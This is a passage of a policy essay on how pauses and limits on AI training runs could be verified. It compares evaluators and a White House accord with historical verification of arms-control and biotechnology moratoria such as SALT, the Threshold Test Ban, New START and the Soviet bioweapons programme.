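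Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators could look for what a company had left out. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

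To confirm the November delay, an evaluator would need a dated plan showing when the run should have started. The evaluator could compare the plan with records of the jobs on Anthropic's clusters and ask engineers what they had worked on. The job records would also show whether the "smaller-scale" research had grown into something close to the delayed run. For the 14-day rule, the evaluator would need to see who had used the new model and for what.

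The non-profit METR has shown that outsiders can learn a lot this way. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), which satellite images could not have shown. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The review also ended before November, when the delayed run had been due to start, so it could not confirm the delay.

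According to the newsletter thezvi, the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation may also hesitate to publish a damaging finding. A company determined to cheat could rent chips through a subsidiary that the evaluator doesn't know about.

Simpler rules would make the evaluators' job easier. One option from Lifland and colleagues is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their computing power for inference for outside users. Auditors could then treat any training as a violation, without deciding whether it was pre-training, safety work or small-scale research. But this would also stop the safety research that the current pauses are meant to make time for.

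### The White House accord

The US government has supported outside checks without requiring them. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that ignored it would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

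Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set some dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should check models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

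Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor and announced a process, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor finds. None of these milestones limits the size or timing of a training run, so a company could meet every one while training as fast as it liked. The auditors could still become useful later if a limit gave them something more specific to check.

### Why antitrust law encourages vague promises

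In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally coordinating to slow AI development. The suit claims that this could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), which appeared nine days after Amodei's first essay and the public replies from Altman and Musk. The lawsuit does not prove that the companies agreed on anything.

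Companies that agree to pause still face a real legal risk under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that agreed to delay better products for safety could expect that case to be cited against them.

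Courts generally require evidence of an agreement, since companies may act alike without one. Suppose two companies promise each other not to start a run above 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 March and let each other's auditors inspect their records. Anyone with access to those records could check the promise, but it would also be strong evidence for a plaintiff. If the heads of the two companies only say in public that the industry should slow down, a plaintiff has much less evidence, and so does anyone checking whether they kept their word. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer separate announcements with no shared numbers, dates or inspections.

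Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Informal encouragement from the White House does not by itself protect companies from antitrust claims. They would need statutory protection, or a law that imposed the limit on each of them directly.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have kept at least one voluntary pause without inspectors. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of them worried about creating new diseases, and in 1973 participants at a scientific conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy turned to the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: adding genes for toxins or new antibiotic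 resistance to bacteria, and joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general, but most genetic research continued.

The pause lasted about seven months, and no confirmed violation is known. It helped that few laboratories had mastered the technique and that the people running them mostly knew one another. Many laboratories also depended on the same materials. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, supplied others with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, and asked recipients to promise in writing not to use it for certain hazardous experiments. Most importantly, academic scientists had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they built their careers on publishing results. An AI company can keep a model secret and still profit from it by using it in its own research.

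The pause also had a foreseeable end. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and NIH-funded laboratories that broke them could lose their grants.

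In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke NIH rules by using a plasmid that the agency had not yet certified in their work on the insulin gene. They said they destroyed the material when they realised the problem, and the journal *Science* made the episode public that September. Because this breach stayed out of public view for months in such an open field, the lack of known violations in 1974 and 1975 is encouraging but doesn't prove that there were none.

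## Arms limits watched from outside: SALT I, the Threshold Test Ban and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union had far stronger reasons to cheat on limits on their nuclear weapons than biologists had to break their 1974 moratorium. Even so, from 1972 the two governments accepted several limits that each side checked only with its own satellites, radars and seismometers.

### The missile freeze of 1972

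On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), which reprints the text with a short history, calls the agreement a "holding action" to give time for more negotiation.

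Both sides promised not to start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, in practice silos, after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. The United States had 1,054 such launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618. The agreement gave no total for either side's land-based launchers, and checking compliance didn't require one, because any newly started silo would be a breach. For submarines, it limited the United States to 710 launchers on 44 modern boats and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62.

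Sidney Graybeal, who had led the American side in talks on compliance, explained why SALT I limited launchers in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Around 1966, American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because national technical means could monitor launchers more easily. Silos, unlike missiles, can't be moved indoors. In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing the missiles and bombers themselves. The Soviet government refused, ostensibly because verification would have required extensive inspections on its territory. Graybeal suspected that it also didn't want to freeze its own inferiority.

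Launchers were easy to count but an imperfect measure of military strength. The agreement let each side put better missiles into existing silos, and both were fitting single missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. The number of warheads therefore kept rising while the number of launchers stayed frozen. A limit on chips or data centres would have the same weakness, since developers with better algorithms can train more capable models on the same hardware.

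The freeze didn't cover mobile missiles. The United States wanted to ban them because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union argued that a freeze shouldn't cover weapons that neither side yet had. Six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal. It declared that the United States would consider any deployment of mobile missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this declaration didn't bind the Soviet Union.

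Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded them. The promise about concealment had a large exception. It didn't require changes to existing construction or assembly practices, so a shipyard that had always fitted out submarines under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation was worried enough to stress in another unilateral statement that the rules applied to submarines being fitted out or in port.

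Satellites could check a freeze on building data centres in much the same way, since a large data centre also takes a long time to build and stays in place. But an ordinary roof hides a training run, and a ban on deliberate concealment wouldn't oblige the owner to remove it. Late discovery is also a bigger problem for training runs than for silos. An illegal silo found two years late is still there and its owner can fill it in, but two years after a prohibited run the violator may have stored copies of the model in several places, and closing the data centre won't get rid of them.

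### How the two sides handled suspicions

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with doubts about compliance. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call a special session. They could discuss "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as suspected breaches, so a government could ask about something odd without accusing the other of cheating. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid.

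By then the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet conduct under the two 1972 agreements. The State Department published an account of them in July 1979, and the committee printed it with its hearing. The Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve a second agreement, SALT II, so it had reason to present the record favourably. The account still records several Soviet lapses, but it concedes none by the United States.

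In 1973 the United States determined that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile sites, which would have been a clear breach if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said they were hardened control centres for launching missiles from other silos. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977, more than three years after noticing the construction.

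The dispute over the SS-19 missile arose because the agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed what "heavy" meant. On the last day of negotiations, the American delegation said it would treat any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service as heavy. The Soviet delegation said it disagreed. When the Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, a large replacement for its older light missiles, the United States complained about its size but conceded that it wasn't a violation.

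A separate rule barred increases of more than 10–15% in the dimensions of existing silos. This left considerable room for larger missiles, since a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). According to a Ford Library record of a White House meeting, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that limiting heavy missiles had been a major American goal throughout the talks. SALT II later distinguished light from heavy missiles by their launch weight and the weight they could carry.

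Graybeal concluded that only agreed language counts. American officials had given Congress the impression that their unilateral statement would help control the SS-19 problem, but it didn't. A government that announced its own definition of a training run, or of a "minor" improvement to an existing model, would be in the same position. But Graybeal also warned against too much precision, since exact limits can encourage the other side to design around them.

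The main Soviet complaint was about the shelters American crews used while working on Minuteman missile silos. The crews had long used covers of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather, but in 1973 they began using prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. Soviet officials called this deliberate concealment. The Americans insisted that the covers were only for weather protection, but cut their size by almost half in 1977. The Soviet side still objected, and the United States stopped using them in May 1979.

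The Americans made a similar complaint in early 1977, when the Soviet Union put a large net over a test silo. Soviet officials said the rules didn't apply, but they removed the net. A data-centre owner who enclosed cooling equipment to reduce noise would also block the view of outside observers, even with no intention of hiding anything.

In one undisputed breach, the Soviet Union missed an early 1976 deadline to dismantle 51 old launchers, which it had to do to make room for new ones on submarines. American analysts saw that the work was behind schedule, but before their government could raise the matter, Soviet officials admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 of the launchers. They promised to finish by 1 June. The United States demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The Soviet Union kept its promise and met the demand.

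Some alarms were false. American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had blinded US satellites, perhaps with lasers. Government analysts had studied the incidents in 1975 and traced them to large fires at broken gas pipelines.

The Commission seems to have handled factual questions well, but disagreements about definitions often had to wait for SALT II. Critics were less satisfied with the official findings, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that "legalistic defenses" could be self-defeating if they ignored the political context of the negotiations.

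Parties to an AI agreement could copy the practice of raising ambiguous events in private, but they would find the facts harder to establish. The unfamiliar silos remained in view while analysts spent years gathering evidence. Investigators can't photograph a computation that has already finished, so they would depend on records and witnesses. An 18-month agreement would also expire before a dispute as long as the one over the silos could end.

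Accusations about secret training runs could also be riskier to make than accusations about missile silos. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising a question, but the most important US sources on silos were cameras and other sensors. If evidence of a secret training run came from one of a few dozen engineers, even a vague question might help the violator identify the source.

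### Observance after the agreements lapsed

The Interim Agreement entered into force on 3 October 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* text. Its five-year term ended in October 1977 with no replacement ready. Shortly before, the two governments had separately stated that they would keep to its limits while they continued to negotiate. When the Commission met in August 1979, almost two years after the expiry, the delegations still exchanged the notifications that its procedures required.

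SALT II, signed in June 1979, never entered into force. It would have capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, and later at 2,250. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Ronald Reagan adopted much the same policy in 1982.

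The arrangement lasted for a time despite American accusations of cheating. Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had violated its commitment to observe SALT II, but decided in June 1985 that mutual restraint was still in the American interest. The United States took a missile submarine out of service that year to stay under a ceiling. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer determine American decisions, and in November the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

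By then the Commission was no longer resolving the main disputes. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, written after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan complained that another year of intensive exchanges had failed to correct Soviet violations. One of the American complaints was certainly justified. In 1983 US satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border, although the ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft and didn't admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty. Satellite detection gave the United States a strong case but didn't produce a quick remedy.

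SALT II shows that two rivals can keep to limits for years without a treaty in force. But each side could roughly count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, and could stop complying if the numbers rose. Two governments that had promised not to train large models would have no comparable count of each other's training runs.

### The Threshold Test Ban and the size of distant explosions

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, whereas both sides had stopped all nuclear explosions during the testing moratorium of 1958–61. The limit was due to apply from 31 March 1976. The treaty didn't enter into force until December 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

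The Threshold Test Ban is a close historical parallel to a compute threshold. Outsiders could easily detect a large explosion, but they had to infer its size from an indirect measurement. The treaty's drafters knew this would be difficult, so a protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and reveal the yields of two past tests in each distinct area, which would let the other side calibrate its instruments. However, the exchange was to take place only on ratification, so for more than 14 years the parties had a numerical limit without the data they had agreed were needed to check it.

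Seismologists estimate yield from an explosion's magnitude, which they calculate from the size of the seismic waves at distant stations:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants depend on where the explosion happens. Nevada, the main American test site, lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves passing down through it. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better. An explosion of the same size therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan.

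| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

These published values are widely used, though estimates vary. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 would calculate a yield of about 465 kilotons, three times the limit, even though the test complied.

American analysts knew about the bias and subtracted a correction, but they disagreed about how large it should be. With b at 0.75, an error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about 36%, and an error of 0.2 changes it by about 85%.

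Even the right correction leaves random error in yield estimates. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, and errors are equally likely in either direction, about half its tests will appear to break the limit. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.5, some legal tests will appear to have yields of up to 225 kilotons. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence of a violation, and analysts have to look at the whole series of tests.

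In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, while acknowledging that the evidence was ambiguous. He repeated the charge in later years. Many seismologists disagreed. In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated Soviet yields from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and lose less energy in the hot rock below, and concluded that the Soviet Union was complying.

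The charge of Soviet cheating depended largely on an uncertain conversion from seismic magnitude to yield. In 1986 the CIA changed its method for estimating Soviet yields, which reportedly lowered its estimates by about 20%. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

The data improved once people could measure closer to the explosions. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near Semipalatinsk. The recordings helped confirm that the rock there transmits seismic waves efficiently.

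The two governments then held the Joint Verification Experiment, setting off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Scientists from both countries took measurements at each. The experiment tested whether an on-site method could measure yield accurately without giving away too much about the weapon. American scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive and sent electrical pulses along it. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The returning pulses showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter, which gave the speed of the shock wave and, from that, the yield.

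The experiment also gave seismologists explosions of known size to check their formulas against. Sykes and Göran Ekström found that seismic and on-site methods gave very similar yields for the Soviet explosion. The American government had wanted on-site measurement, and a new protocol in 1990 allowed it for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The protocol came too late to be of much use, because the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, two months before the treaty entered into force.

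Anyone estimating the size of a training run from a site's power supply faces a similar conversion problem. If a monitor assumes that chips run at 40% of full speed and they actually run at 30%, the estimate will be a third too high. If the monitor assumes older chips than the site has, the estimate will be too low. The parties could reduce these errors with a joint experiment in which one side carries out a training run of known size and the other tries to measure it.

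Large AI training runs don't produce a signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear test. A 150-kiloton explosion sends waves through the whole planet that the testing country can't stop, and seismologists can time it to within a fraction of a second. A data centre's power use doesn't distinguish training from other work, so even with perfectly calibrated instruments, monitors might not know whether there had been a run to measure.

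A nuclear test lasts less than a second, but the knowledge gained from it is permanent, as the model produced by a training run can be. Proving that a test exceeded the limit wouldn't have taken that knowledge away.

### New START after inspections stopped

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, began with much stronger checks. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside a missile, so inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

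New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports. Russia and the United States still extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he couldn't allow American inspectors into nuclear sites while NATO countries openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but the Kremlin promised to keep to the treaty's caps. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both sides said they were still observing the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

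The caps therefore lasted almost six years without inspections, and nearly three without full data exchanges. But in its January 2025 report to Congress, the State Department said it couldn't confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2024. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Donald Trump later said that the treaty was being "grossly violated", a much stronger claim than the report's finding on warhead numbers. Russia's refusal to allow inspections was a clear breach, as the State Department had found in January 2023.

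New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry, so a country could deploy more than 1,550 actual warheads and still comply. Outside estimates of actual warheads therefore don't show whether either country exceeded the limit. According to Fox News, experts think each country has about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range systems, but both could still be within the limit under the treaty's counting rule. A FLOP total would depend just as heavily on counting rules, such as whether it included the computation behind a larger model used for distillation.

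New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump didn't take up the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, but the Chinese government refused. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that extending the treaty wouldn't have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that it covered neither China's growing arsenal nor Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia wants any new limits to cover Britain and France.

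The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly. Axios had reported that they discussed informally observing the old limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 1977, by contrast, informal statements were enough to prolong the Interim Agreement. The one practical step this time was to restore a high-level channel between the two militaries, suspended since 2021.

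Six months later, a source told Kommersant that there was still no dialogue on a replacement and that Moscow saw no point in proposing new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

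The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That principle doesn't limit the number of weapons. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders have little basis for judging whether either country has put more warheads on its missiles since February.

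Nine years of earlier inspections made the years without them less risky. Each side knew the other's bases, missiles and usual practices, and could compare new satellite pictures with that knowledge. A few extra warheads would also have mattered little when each side had about 4,000. An interim AI agreement would begin with no record of past inspections, and a single undetected run could produce a model unlike any the other side had.

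## Pledges without checks and freezes with inspectors at declared sites only

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, they had no history of inspecting one another. Their moratorium is one of four cases in which governments made a promise that the other side could check only partly or not at all.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

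The three governments stopped testing without a treaty while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recounts that the United States announced a voluntary suspension from 31 October 1958 and that the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November. In December 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower loosened the American pledge, saying that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce it first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

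The three governments had not agreed on any verification. Each could hope to detect a large explosion from abroad by its seismic waves or radioactive debris in the air, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. American intelligence agencies wrote an estimate in April 1961 on whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret, and in September they still had not ruled it out.

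On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The US government already knew through intelligence channels that the announcement was coming, and the White House replied about two hours after the broadcast, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. The Soviet tests began on 1 September. President John F. Kennedy said in a televised address the following March that the Soviet Union had conducted more than 40 tests in two months (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962).

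The Soviet Union could not have prepared that many tests in two days. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told a meeting at the Kremlin in July that he would end the moratorium. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. An American estimate of 7 September, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), put the decision in late July and concluded that contingency work at the test sites had been going on for many months. In November Herbert Scoville of the CIA told senior officials that the logistics had probably begun in the spring and the heavy build-up in the north in July, and that design work on the weapons had obviously continued since 1958.

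None of this work broke the moratorium, which covered only explosions, but it is a clear example of a prepared breakout. The minutes of Scoville's meeting, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, show that American officials thought they could do little about another breakout. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried most that a test ban treaty would not stop Soviet preparations for another series. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether the treaty could include a term against them, but nobody could think of one. Another official suggested that the United States prepare too, but Seaborg thought this was not feasible.

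Kennedy explained in his address that a free society couldn't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on standby until some other country broke an agreement. Less than a year into the moratorium, much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had already moved to other work. The longer a pause lasts, the more the side that takes it seriously loses its ability to respond quickly, while a side that secretly plans to resume can keep its team together.

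A training limit would have the same gap. A state could legally collect data, write training code and run small experiments with a date for resuming large runs already in mind. The honest side would probably recover faster than the American weapons laboratories did, because its chips would still be running permitted work, but it would have to reassemble its staff.

Khrushchev gave his own reasons to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, on 7 September. According to the Soviet record, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he said that France had continued to test, that the Western system of control was "in essence" espionage, and that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its rivals. He also told Nehru that the largest bomb in the new series would be 20 megatons. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that Kennedy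 estimated at 58 megatons and later accounts at about 50.

The United States resumed underground testing in mid-September but waited until late April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In January 1963 he did postpone underground tests in Nevada during talks in Washington and New York, but he kept the test programme ready and refused another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

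The treaty the three governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, after a dispute over how many inspections a full ban would need. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that underground testing then became routine. The negotiators had limited the ban to what each side could check from outside, and the arms competition continued through underground testing.

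### Secret American experiments during the moratorium

The United States also acted in secret during the moratorium. In June 1959 two scientists at Los Alamos reported that some weapons in the American stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if a crash or fire set off their high explosive at a single point. The concern applied to four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. Computers of the time couldn't determine whether the weapons were safe, and the moratorium ruled out a normal test.

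Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. Scientists would detonate a weapon's high explosive around much less uranium or plutonium than a bomb needs. They would start with so little that no chain reaction was possible, then add small amounts until they detected one starting. From that they could calculate how the full weapon would behave.

When the moratorium began, nobody had discussed whether it covered experiments this small. The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure that the president understood his staff's work and that the work was honest and consistent with national policy. Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. At the end of December 1959 Bradbury received word that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The government did not announce the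 programme but kept a statement ready in case it had to.

Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments, the first on 12 January 1960, at depths of 50 to 100 feet. The Livermore laboratory carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest nuclear energy release at Los Alamos equalled four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, less than a five-millionth of a kiloton. No foreign instrument could have identified it. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until 1976, when George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, mentioned it in his memoirs.

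Whether the experiments broke the moratorium depends on the meaning of "test", which one party decided in 1960 without telling the others. Scoville, by then a prominent opponent of nuclear testing, accepted that the experiments were not bomb tests "because there was no nuclear yield". Thorn and Westervelt agree with his conclusion but point out that some of the experiments did release a little nuclear energy. They suggest counting something as a nuclear explosion only if the nuclear material releases at least as much energy per gram as high explosive does. That definition is reasonable, but they proposed it 27 years after the first experiment, and they worked for the laboratory that carried it out.

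The experiments were of little use for designing new weapons, but they helped Los Alamos modify an existing one to make it safer. In 1966 an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in two of its four bombs detonated without a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the modification had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear blast more than a thousandfold. The experiments also rebuilt a test team, which helped the United States resume testing in 1961. A Soviet official who had learned of them might reasonably have seen that as preparation for new tests.

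The secrecy also caused trouble inside the American government. During test-ban negotiations in the late 1970s, officials argued at length over which small experiments a treaty should allow, but most of them didn't know about the earlier experiments at Los Alamos. They settled on a limit of 100 pounds of nuclear energy release, 250 times the largest release in the Los Alamos experiments.

Similar questions would come up under a limit on training runs. A government might decide that a long safety evaluation that adjusts a model's weights does not count as training, and its lawyers might sincerely agree. If the parties haven't settled the point in writing, the government has no obvious reason to mention it.

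### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, was meant to be permanent. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but may keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes. A British draft had included verification and a ban on research for weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

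The Soviet Union declared in 1975 that it had no biological weapons, a few years after deciding to build a new generation of them. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the idea to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the surest way to get money for genetic engineering. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

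#### Why the Soviet Union did not believe the American renunciation

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and reporters watched the stocks being destroyed. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. The Soviet health minister, who led the delegation, complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterwards the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still making biological weapons.

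In Zilinskas's view, senior intelligence officers must have known better, but they didn't necessarily tell decision-makers. American agencies may have made matters worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false information until mid-1971, including claims that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. Historians have found no mention of these claims in the available Politburo documents, so their effect is uncertain. Still, the United States really had stopped, and it could not convince the Soviet Union of this even though it was open to a visit.

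#### How so large a programme stayed secret

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that the programme had 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, while other accounts go up to 65,000. Its civilian part, Biopreparat, also did genuine civilian work. The fermenters at one of Biopreparat's factories, in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, held 20,000 litres.

Biopreparat kept its purpose secret by telling different people different things. The public story was that an institute did civilian research. Staff with some clearance learned that it also worked on defence against biological weapons, which the convention allows. Only a few people officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know this. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist thought only a child could have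 failed to understand what the work was for. But someone who only suspects a breach is less useful to a foreign government than someone who has seen the plans.

The Soviet case suggests that a secret AI project might not leak even if it employs many people. Tens of thousands worked in the Soviet project for years before one of them defected to the West. They lived in a police state with closed borders, which few AI engineers do, but a government could impose similar restrictions on an AI project it considered vital.

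#### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them across part of the city and several villages beyond it. At least 64 people died, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

Reports from émigrés reached the West within months, and the United States raised the matter with Moscow in 1980. Soviet officials answered this and later questions by accusing the Americans of harming the convention and endangering détente. They also closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk. In the late 1980s Soviet doctors presented the meat story to scientists in the United States, and some found it plausible.

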